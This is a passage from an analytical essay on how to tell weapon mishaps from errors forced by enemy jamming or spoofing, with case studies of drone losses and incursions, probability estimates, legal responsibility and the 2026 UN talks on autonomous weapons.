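Investigators also give less attention to mishaps involving cheap weapons. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap investigation process*, a mishap that kills someone or costs at least $2.5 million usually gets a board with several high-ranking members, while an event that costs less than $25,000 gets a single investigator. This is a sensible way to ration investigators, but an enemy may practise forcing errors on cheap drones first.

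Friendly fire has stricter rules. The Department of Defense counts an incident as friendly fire if American or allied forces mistakenly hit their own side while fighting an enemy, or while firing at what they think is one, even if they damage only equipment. The regional commander must order a legal investigation, which gathers evidence for claims, discipline and public release. Investigators in a separate safety investigation look for ways to prevent a repeat, and the department keeps their analysis confidential so that witnesses will speak openly. Nobody may conduct both investigations of the same incident.

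If an enemy spoofs an American munition into hitting American troops, the exemption for enemy action doesn't rule out a safety investigation. The instruction has no equivalent exception to that exemption if the munition hits a foreign village instead, so someone could argue that no safety investigation is necessary.

The instruction also requires friendly-fire notices to go to Joint Forces Command, which was supposed to keep a shared database of causes. The Pentagon closed that command in 2011, but the 2019 amendment did not change the recipient.

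### Whose intention counts

Machine-learning researchers also divide failures by intention, but they mean the attacker's intention. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues published in 2019, calls a failure intentional if an adversary deliberately subverts the system, and unintentional if the system produces a formally correct but unsafe result on its own.

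Intention in the Pentagon's flowchart must mean the department's own intention, since otherwise the flowchart wouldn't need a later exemption for enemy action. If an enemy's decoy draws a munition onto a friendly truck, the outcome is unintended in the Pentagon's sense, but the failure is intentional in the researchers' sense. A report that says only "unintentional" could therefore mislead readers who use the other definition.

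The researchers' categories of intentional and unintentional failure don't exactly match forced errors and mishaps. Their intentional failures include stealing a copy of a model, which may never make a weapon do anything wrong. They list misleading inputs in both categories, because some images that fool a network come from attackers and others occur naturally. Finding that an image fooled the recogniser therefore doesn't establish whether an enemy put it there. The taxonomy also has no rule for an incident that involves both kinds of failure, because it classifies ways of failing rather than incidents.

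### The order of the inquiry

Investigators should secure the logs and wreckage first, because evidence disappears quickly. In the Air Force, the commander of the nearest base appoints an interim board to preserve evidence until the main board arrives, usually a day or two later. If a weapon was out of contact, its wreck may be behind enemy lines, but its own side still has the ground station's log, the orders loaded before launch and the recordings from other weapons in the area. Someone should also set aside an unused weapon with the same software before the next update changes that software.

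An inquiry can sometimes find the likely cause of a crash without most of the wreck. In August 2025 an American Reaper drone lost engine power in the Middle East. Its crew, in South Dakota, flew it for nearly ten minutes without power and made a hard landing. US forces removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that the investigation board still found that a damaged wire in the fuel system was the likely cause. But the crew had contact with the drone as it came down and could describe two failed attempts to restart the engine, an account that an inquiry would lack if the weapon had lost contact.

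The next task is to establish when the weapon lost contact and when it took its first wrong action. The first wrong action is often a step before the attack, such as a wrong position estimate or a permission that should have lapsed. If that action came before the enemy started jamming, the jamming can't have caused it.

This comparison requires clocks that agree, because a difference between them can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the weapon's log shows a wrong label at 14:02:40 and the ground station's log shows jamming from 14:03:10. If the weapon's log records the last message before the jamming at 14:00:20 and the ground station's log records it at 14:01:00, the weapon's clock was 40 seconds behind the ground station's. The wrong label therefore came at 14:03:20 on the ground station's clock, ten seconds after the jamming began.

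Investigators then look for the same interference on nearby receivers, such as those in other drones, aircraft, ships and phones. If only one weapon had trouble, a broken antenna is a likely explanation, although a narrow jamming beam could also affect just one. If many receivers had trouble at once, something outside the weapon disturbed them. The source may not have been the enemy, because forces also jam their own equipment by accident. To find out, investigators need the transmitter's location, or at least its direction, and a record of what their own side's jammers were doing.

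If the weapon's inputs survive, engineers can replay them on an identical computer with the same software, first as recorded and then with the interference removed. If the error occurs in all 50 replays with the interference and in none of 50 without it, the interference very probably helped cause the error. If the error occurs equally often in both sets, the interference was probably irrelevant. Some faults depend on timing to within a few thousandths of a second, so an error that never reappears in a replay may still have been a software error.

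These results help answer the two questions that decide the case: whether the error would have happened without the enemy's act, and whether a sound design would have withstood that act.

Answering the second question requires a standard that existed before the incident, because otherwise every successful enemy attack would prove the design defective. The Pentagon's requirement that weapons work against "realistic and practicable countermeasures" is a reasonable starting point. Ordinary jamming is clearly one, so a weapon that attacks its own side when jammed has a defect. An enemy attack that took a national laboratory two years to develop might not fit that description.

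### The four cases

The answers give four cases. An enemy act counts here only if the error would not have happened without it.

| | No design defect | Design defect |
|---|---|---|
| **No enemy act** | Mishap, for example an order that went out of date | Mishap, for example a coding mistake in the boundary |
| **Enemy act** | Forced error that beat a sound design | Forced error that exploited or triggered a defect |

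The bottom right case causes the most argument. Suppose a loitering munition is looking for enemy vehicles north of a river, with friendly troops to the south. The enemy jams the munition's link. It is supposed to keep searching inside its boundary, but a coding mistake in the fallback software reverses the boundary check, so it may attack only outside the area. It flies south and destroys a friendly truck.

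Engineers recover the recordings and run four sets of replays:

| Link | Fallback software | Attacks on the friendly truck |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed | Original | 20 of 20 |
| Working | Original | 0 of 20 |
| Antenna unplugged, no jamming | Original | 20 of 20 |
| Jammed | Corrected | 0 of 20 |

The first two rows show that the munition would not have hit the truck if its link had kept working. If nothing else would have cut the link, the attack was a forced error. The third row shows that any lost link would have triggered the fault, even without an enemy. The fourth shows that a sound design would have withstood the jamming.

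The contractor will prefer to blame the jammer, and the unit that lost the truck will probably blame the code. Both are right, because the truck would have survived if either the jamming or the software fault had been absent. The finding should therefore record both a software fault, which could recur when a hill blocks the signal, and a forced error, because an enemy may have just learned how to turn the munition around.

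The jammer's crew may not have expected this and may only have wanted to protect a vehicle. It is still a forced error, because the definition depends on what the enemy did, not what they expected.

The first question works poorly when a second cause would soon have led to much the same error. Suppose the munition's route would have taken it behind a ridge a minute later, cutting the link anyway. The same fault would then have sent it south, and it would probably have hit the same truck. On a strict reading, the jamming made no difference and the attack was a mishap. That seems too generous to the enemy, whose jamming actually cut the link. A careful finding would state that the enemy's act triggered the error and that the ridge would have triggered nearly the same one.

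Under the US instruction, none of this would affect whether to investigate. The munition hit its own side, so the incident is friendly fire and requires both inquiries.

### Estimating the probability of an attack

Often the recordings are gone and investigators can't run any replays. They can still estimate how probable an attack is. Suppose that 20 percent of a force's drone losses are due to enemy attack. Nearby receivers are disturbed in 90 percent of the losses due to attack and in 5 percent of the others. The table shows what this means for 1,000 losses:

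| Cause of loss | Receivers disturbed | Receivers not disturbed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Anything else | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

If a drone disappears and nearby receivers were disturbed, it belongs to the group of 220, of which 180 were attacks, so the probability of an attack rises from 20 percent to about 82 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 0.18 / 0.22. If the receivers were not disturbed, the probability falls to 20 in 780, or about 2.6 percent.

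An investigator who called every loss with disturbed receivers an attack would still be wrong in 40 of the 220 cases. The probability of attack also depends heavily on the assumed share of all losses caused by attacks. Disturbed receivers would raise the probability to about 49 percent if that share were 5 percent, and to about 95 percent if it were half.

The starting figure usually comes from earlier findings, which can be biased. If investigators have been labelling doubtful losses as attacks, the apparent share of attacks rises, and they become more likely to judge the next doubtful loss an attack too.

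The 5 percent figure matters just as much, because disturbed receivers are strong evidence of an attack only where they are rare in losses with other causes. The figure includes losses that had another cause but happened while a jammer was running. Near a front line where both sides jam all day, receivers might be disturbed in 80 percent of the losses with other causes. The probability of an attack would then be only about 22 percent, up from the starting 20 percent.

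More evidence can change the estimate. Suppose engineers do recover the recordings, and the error reappears when they replay them without the interference. This might happen in 10 percent of attacks and 60 percent of other losses. The odds of an attack were 180 to 40, or 4.5 to 1. The new evidence divides those odds by six, which gives 0.75 to 1, or a probability of about 43 percent.

This works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. A second disturbed receiver on the same ship adds almost nothing to the first, because whatever disturbed one would have disturbed both. Counting the two as separate evidence would raise the probability from 82 to almost 99 percent without justification.

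### Who holds the evidence

In the best-known disputes, the evidence is split between opponents.

| Incident | Wreck | Orders and link records | Records of any jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drone in Iran, 2011 | Iran | United States | Iran |
| Russian S-70 in Ukraine, 2024 | Ukraine | Russia | Ukraine |
| Russian drones in Poland, 2025 | Poland | Russia | Mainly Ukraine |
| Ukrainian drones in Latvia, 2026 | Latvia | Ukraine | Russia |

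No party can complete the inquiry alone, and each can publish whatever suits it, so a public statement is useful evidence mainly when it hurts the side that makes it.

### The RQ-170 in Iran

The CIA surveillance drone that Iran captured in December 2011 was an RQ-170, an unarmed stealth aircraft. The US-led force in Afghanistan said it might be a drone whose operators had lost control of it over western Afghanistan, and American officials blamed a malfunction. Iranian media first reported that Iran had shot the drone down. Iranian officials then said an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it, and the Iranian engineer's account of jamming and spoofing came later.

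Iran's change of story counts somewhat against the claim of an electronic capture, since people who had planned one should have known from the start that they hadn't shot the drone down. But early reports are often confused, and the media may not have been told.

The best evidence for Iran's account is the condition of the airframe. When Iran showed the drone on television, it looked nearly whole, although banners hid its underside. A drone that an enemy has guided to a landing is more likely to survive than one that has failed. But an intact airframe isn't conclusive, because a failed drone can also come down gently if it glides onto flat desert. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that attacks cause 5 percent of such losses, and that the airframe survives in 60 percent of attacks and 10 percent of other losses. Finding the airframe intact would then raise the probability of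 an attack from 5 percent to 24 percent.

Each government had reasons to prefer its own account, so Iran's claim and the American denial are both weak evidence. Iran would gain prestige from having beaten an advanced American aircraft, and might deter further flights. The United States would rather admit a broken part than a weakness that other countries could exploit in the rest of its fleet.

A mishap seems more likely, mainly because Shepard and colleagues raised doubts about spoofing encrypted military signals. If Iran did jam the link and the drone then came down because its fallback failed, the incident would belong in the bottom right of the four cases, and both governments would have been partly correct. American link records could show whether the signal faded, stopped suddenly or disappeared under noise, but the United States has not published them.

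### The S-70 over Ukraine

On October 5, 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a jet-powered combat drone about as large as a fighter, near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The drone fell on Ukrainian-held ground. Russia's defence ministry gave no public explanation.

In the usual account, the drone stopped responding to its operators and the pilot destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Commentators disagreed about whether a fault or Ukrainian jamming had cut the link. Video from the ground appears to show the two aircraft flying near each other before the missile hit, which makes it less likely that the pilot mistook the drone for an enemy aircraft.

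If the usual account is right, the pilot meant to destroy the drone, so the shootdown wasn't a failure. Under the American flowchart, an intended outcome isn't a mishap, and the Air Force doesn't require a report when its forces destroy equipment to prevent capture. An inquiry therefore has to start with the drone's first wrong action, which may have come several minutes before the missile. The American board did this with the Reaper, treating its demolition as separate from the fuel failure.

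The best evidence may come from the fighter, because it was flying near the drone with its own satellite receiver and radios. If Ukrainian jamming was strong enough to cut off the drone, the fighter's pilot might well have noticed interference too. If the fighter's equipment worked normally, a fault is more likely than jamming, although the drone's data link could have used a different frequency. Ukraine has the wreck, but the missile and the crash will have destroyed some of the evidence.

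Russia has reason to stay silent whether the cause was a fault or jamming, so its silence doesn't favour either explanation. Blaming a fault would embarrass Sukhoi, the drone's maker. Sukhoi would be less embarrassed if Russia blamed jamming, but that would publicise the success of Ukraine's jammers and suggest that other S-70s were vulnerable. Ukraine would gain from claiming that its jammers had beaten one of Russia's most advanced drones. The public evidence doesn't establish why the link was lost.

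### Drones that strayed into NATO countries

The drone in any of these incidents may instead have gone where its commander sent it, in which case the incident was neither a mishap nor a forced error.

On the night of September 9–10, 2025, Poland counted 19 intrusions by Russian drones, and NATO aircraft shot down some of the drones. Polish leaders called the intrusions deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Belarus said the drones had gone off course because of electronic warfare. If that is true and Ukraine did the jamming, the intrusions were forced errors.

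The number of drones that reached Poland makes a series of unrelated faults very unlikely. Ukraine counted more than 400 drones in that night's attack. If one in 100 had strayed independently, about four would have reached Poland, and the chance of 19 or more would have been less than one in a million. But the number doesn't show that Russia sent the drones on purpose, because a single jammer could have diverted a whole group. The routes loaded into the recovered drones would be much better evidence.

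Poland had reason to stress that the incident was a deliberate attack, since this strengthened its case for more allied air defence. Russia and Belarus both wanted to avoid a confrontation with NATO, so the safest explanation for them to give was an accident.

In 2026 most of the argument was about Ukrainian drones. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare for the drones that hit the Latvian fuel depot in May. Latvia's armed forces gave the same explanation for a drone that NATO jets shot down near Balvi, in north-eastern Latvia, according to Radio Svoboda (2026). According to AFP's *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*, authorities were still investigating where the drone came from. Investigators can't be sure what diverted a drone until they know whose it was and what route it had.

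Russia says that nothing diverted the drones. Mikhail Galuzin, a deputy foreign minister, said that the Baltic states had been enabling Ukrainian attacks, according to Sputnik's *Baltic States Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure* (2026). Sputnik's Georgian service (2026) reported that when the Kremlin's spokesman was asked whether Moscow would present evidence, he replied that Russia knew well where the drones flew from. The Russian state owns both outlets.

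The Baltic states' embassies in Moscow denied giving permission and described the incursions as a consequence of the war, according to Govorit Moskva (2026), a Moscow radio station. This is a weaker claim than the one Latvia's armed forces made, because it is also true of a drone that drifted off course by itself. In November a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman said that Ukraine sends its long-range drones only through Russian airspace and had never asked to use its partners' airspace, according to 24 Kanal (2026), a Ukrainian broadcaster.

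Russia, Ukraine and the Baltic governments all had something to gain from their accounts. Russia could use claims of Baltic complicity to justify threats against NATO members. Ukraine needed to keep its partners' support after its drones had damaged their property, and Baltic governments preferred to blame Russia rather than a country they were helping. But Russia's account fits the events worst. If Latvia had agreed to let the drones through, it is hard to see why two hit a Latvian fuel depot and NATO jets shot down another.

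Rejecting Russia's account doesn't establish that Russia diverted the drones. Ships and airliners around the eastern Baltic have reported interference with satellite navigation for years, so nearby receivers would probably have been disturbed either way. This is the case in which disturbed receivers raise the probability of a forced error only from 20 to about 22 percent.

Data stored on the drones would be better evidence, because it could show whether a receiver lost its satellite signals or accepted a false position. Investigators could also check the weather that night, since a drone that ended up upwind of its route probably didn't just drift. Latvia has wrecks and Ukraine has flight plans. As partners, they could combine this evidence, which the opponents in the other disputes can't do.

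Investigators may have little evidence, as the night before November 11 shows. According to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026), four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons approached from Belarus. If the drones were Ukrainian and Ukraine plans routes only through Russia, they had left their routes before they reached Lithuania. Their first wrong action would then have happened over Belarus or Russia, where Baltic investigators can't collect evidence.

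On November 27 another drone briefly crossed into Latvia. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reports that Latvia launched an interceptor drone, which returned to its launch site. According to Cole, the military did not say whose drone had crossed the border or whether anyone had destroyed it. Without a known owner, a flight plan or a wreck, the right finding is "undetermined", even if earlier drones on the same border had a known cause.

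## What changes once the cause is known

After a mishap, the weapon's owner can estimate how often the same conditions will recur, repair the defect and warn everyone else who uses the weapon. If an enemy forced the error, the owner has to expect the enemy to try again, quickly protect every copy of the weapon and consider whether a warning would also give the enemy useful information.

Suppose a force makes 40 flights a day and needs ten days to write, test and install a repair. If the error was a mishap that happens on one flight in 2,000, the force can expect 0.2 more wrong attacks in those 400 flights, with an 18 percent chance of at least one. If an enemy caused the error with a transmitter that reaches a quarter of the flights and works on half of those, the force can expect 50 more wrong attacks in the same period.

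The cause also affects which weapons to repair first. If the fault appears only in snow, weapons in the desert can wait. But if the enemy triggers the fault with a transmitter that can be moved to any part of the front, every unrepaired weapon there is at risk. An enemy who captures a repaired weapon can also compare its software with an older version, see what the engineers changed, and attack the weapons that still lack the change.

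### Whether to tell others

Allies who use the same weapon need to know about a mishap, and telling them usually does the owner little harm beyond embarrassment. But the owner has reason to keep the exact conditions that caused it out of public reports until the fault is fixed, because an enemy could recreate them.

After a forced error, a public announcement can give the enemy information it lacked. A jamming crew that saw a munition turn south and disappear may not know that the munition destroyed one of its owner's trucks. If the owner announces that jamming reversed the munition's boundary check, the crew learns what its jamming did and how to do it again.

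The owner can often give allies an instruction without explaining the reason for it. For example, "Do not fly this munition for more than 20 minutes without a link" protects an ally and reveals fairly little to an eavesdropper. But the instruction has to be exact, unlike the US Army's vague warning to Patriot users before the Dhahran attack.

Secrecy about the flaw becomes less useful once the force has repaired every copy of the weapon. It is hardest to justify when civilian aircraft or ships use the same vulnerable receiver, because the force is then keeping their crews from learning about a danger they face.

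### The rest of the fleet

Investigators may need weeks to find the cause, but the commander has to decide on the first day what to do with the other weapons.

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Ground every copy | The next error could kill many people | Troops lose a weapon they may need |
| Restrict use | Can work whatever the cause | Some missions become impossible |
| Patch the software | Removes a fault from the whole fleet | May fix the wrong fault, and needs new tests |
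| Carry on | Stopping could cost more lives than the fault | A second error is much harder to excuse |

Even a small chance that an enemy forced the error can affect this decision. In the example of 40 flights a day, a 5 percent chance raises the expected number of further wrong attacks from 0.2 to about 2.7. The higher figure assumes that the enemy knows the trick worked and uses it at every opportunity, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

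Restricting use is probably the best first step if one restriction covers both a mishap and an error forced by an enemy. If operators had withdrawn permission for the munition with the reversed boundary check to attack without a link, neither a jammer nor a broken antenna could have led to the strike on the truck.

Grounding a weapon is easier to justify when others can do its work than when it is a ship's only defence against missiles. An enemy might force one error just to get a whole class of weapons grounded, so the grounding order should include an end date and a question to answer by then. The force could, for example, fly unarmed copies with recorders over the same ground at the same time of day. If they go wrong there and nowhere else, something about the place is responsible. Normal flights would not rule out enemy interference, because the enemy may have switched off its transmitter.

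A hasty patch can make matters worse. If engineers retrain the target recogniser when a false position caused the failure, the old weakness remains and the force also has a new network it has barely tested.

A safety officer might overlook one advantage of continuing to fly the drones. If the enemy sees none in the air the morning after a strike, it can guess that its trick worked.

### Who answers for the error

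A state can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a machine chose the target. Under the Hague rules of 1907 and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a war is responsible for what the members of its armed forces do, including launching weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from an expert group at UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, contains the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

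Lawyers disagree about when a malfunction violates the law. An attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so a strike on the wrong target isn't automatically a violation. On one common view, a state that tested its weapon properly and could not have foreseen the malfunction has broken no rule and owes no compensation. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has argued that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no person acted intentionally or recklessly. Governments sometimes pay without admitting legal liability. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed on those terms to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner.

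Convicting an individual is harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander who reasonably expected a weapon to hit a tank is therefore unlikely to be guilty of a war crime if it hits a school. Commanders can also be held responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but this rule is hard to apply to a weapon because a weapon can't commit a crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for some acts of an autonomous weapon. Critics reply that people still decide to build it, approve it and launch it. Their reply is convincing when someone ignored a known fault, but less convincing when hundreds of people each made a reasonable decision.

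The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, focuses on the launch. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a draft ban on using autonomous weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The ban suits weapons that lose contact, because the launch is the commander's last chance to control them. Someone who launches a weapon over a town with no idea what it will do after an outage would break the rule at launch, whatever later causes the failure.

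Enemy interference does not always excuse the state that used the weapon. The law of state responsibility excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply, but the excuse fails if the state assumed the risk. Jamming is an ordinary part of war, so a state that sends a weapon into a jammed area has arguably assumed the risk of a lost link. It would have a better case if the enemy used a method that nobody had seen before.

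The enemy may also be responsible. A force that deliberately steers someone else's munition into a village has arguably carried out an attack on that village. If the force only jammed the munition's link to its commander to protect a vehicle, the case against it is much weaker, though it must also take care to spare civilians. Any responsibility it bears doesn't cancel that of the state that launched the munition.

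After investigators report that a certain kind of jamming turns the munition around, the next such strike is foreseeable and can no longer be excused as a surprise. A commander who kept using the munition without restrictions would have to explain why.

### Convincing the other side

If the weapon hits another country's forces, its owner may have to convince that country within hours that the strike was an error. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes five invented crises, one of which centers on weapons that are out of contact.

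The scenario begins when an American combat drone classifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and fires first. Both machines are destroyed along with their logs, and each country blames the other. In the fighting that follows, each side destroys much of the other's satellite communications in the Pacific. Before losing its satellites, the United States ordered a few stealthy robotic submarines to patrol the South China Sea and sink any Chinese navy ship they meet. Two weeks later, the UN arranges a ceasefire, but one of the submarines can't receive the news and sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials admit that they can't call off the submarines until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

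The basic mechanism is sound. The submarine follows an order that was valid when it left, like the munition that destroyed artillery after a ceasefire. But several details of the crisis depend on choices the United States could have made differently.

The order could have expired after a week unless someone renewed it. Navies can also reach submerged submarines without satellites, using very-low-frequency radio from stations on land, although a small robotic submarine might lack a suitable antenna and China might have bombed the stations. The location is also odd because the Strait of Malacca lies outside the South China Sea, so unless the order also covered the strait, the submarine had left its patrol area. China could then reasonably doubt any American promise about where the other submarines were.

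The most damaging choice was to stay silent until after the sinking. If American negotiators had disclosed the submarines before the ceasefire began, China could have kept its ships out of the danger area. The United States would have given up some secrecy and bargaining power, but the ceasefire might have survived. The 1907 convention on naval mines similarly requires belligerents to announce, as soon as military needs allow, the danger zones of anchored mines they no longer watch.

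Leys also describes a crisis in which a claim of accident helps. A Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Russia says that the targeting system may have malfunctioned, which nobody can check. The United States doesn't want a war, so it uses the uncertainty as a reason not to retaliate. Leys overstates the point in writing that "if there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," because the state that owns the battery can still be blamed, and Leys grants that leaders may blame it anyway.

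The two scenarios end differently largely because Russia can switch off its battery, while the United States can't stop its submarines. An accident that is over lets both sides back down. If the owner admits that the weapon may strike again, the other side has to keep defending itself, even if it believes the owner.

India's BrahMos launch of March 9, 2022 fits this explanation. The unarmed cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without hurting anyone. Two days later, India said that a technical malfunction during maintenance had led to an accidental launch. India did not accept Pakistan's demand for a joint inquiry, but Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile had already crashed, and no others followed. Pakistan might not have been as patient if a hundred people had died.

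### Why a claim of accident is cheap

A state can claim that a strike was an accident even if it ordered the strike. Suppose the victim estimates a 30 percent chance that the strike was deliberate. If states claim an accident after 95 percent of real accidents and 80 percent of deliberate strikes, the claim lowers that estimate only to about 27 percent.

Actions that require a sacrifice are more persuasive. Suppose the owner also grounds its fleet and lets foreign inspectors examine an identical weapon. If states would take both steps after 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of deliberate strikes, the chance that the strike was deliberate falls to about 3 percent.

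The owner often most wants to hide the evidence most likely to convince the victim, because logs that show how false signals deceived the weapon would also show how to deceive the next one. The owner could show them to a neutral country that both sides trust, if there is one. If the weapon was out of contact and its memory is gone, the owner may have only the orders loaded before launch, which it could have forged. Leys is right that even a recorder that survives has limited value once a malfunction has started a conflict.

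A warning before the strike is much more believable, because it gives the other side a chance to shoot the weapon down. This is the best argument for a hotline. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. A similar agreement for autonomous weapons could require the owner to report a runaway weapon's last known position, heading, speed and remaining fuel. But a hotline helps only if someone uses it. The Indian and Pakistani militaries had one, yet Pakistan complained that India had not informed it at once about the BrahMos.

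States could also agree on markings or signals that identify autonomous weapons. In civil aviation, an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link can transmit the transponder code 7400. A weapon on a peacetime patrol could do the same, but in a war few commanders would accept a signal that helps the enemy shoot the weapon down.

Such steps are confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of the agreed limits used in arms control. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw this distinction in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and suggest that it may be too early for arms control of AI, partly because there is no accepted way to verify compliance. Nuclear inspectors could use radiation detectors to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, but no equivalent test can show what a neural network will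 do.

This objection is strong against a limit set in software. If two states agree that their drones must stop attacking ten minutes after losing contact, either could change the timer soon after an inspection. A limit on fuel or battery capacity is easier to check and caps how far a runaway drone can go, but it would also restrict the weapon when its link is working.

### What the UN conference agreed

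On November 21, 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons, ended a review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. They gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide later whether it should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention works by consensus, and opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a stronger mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

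The mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons in general and, as JURIST describes it, does not single out loss of contact. The group's earlier report, adopted on September 4, does touch on it by describing such a weapon in terms of what it is "capable of" doing without a human operator, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The chair explained that the weapon's purpose and main function don't matter, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. A drone that people normally supervise would therefore seem to qualify if it can choose and kill targets after its link fails.

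The December 2025 draft went further. It provided that states should limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable or destroy itself. Only a weapon's ability to disable or destroy itself works once it is out of contact.

It is unclear how much of this survived. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three later drafts before the final report. Austria complained that a few delegations had made late changes and that important paragraphs were gone, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The July 2026 draft already lacked a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and in August the ICRC asked states to restore it. That rule would prevent some mishaps caused by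 outdated orders. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon arrives.

States also disagree about how much control the agreed wording requires. Türkiye stated on the record that it doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. Under either position, a weapon could lawfully operate out of contact.

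The draft would help little in a crisis. It requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war, but it does not require them to warn another country that a weapon is out of control or to show that country the findings afterwards.
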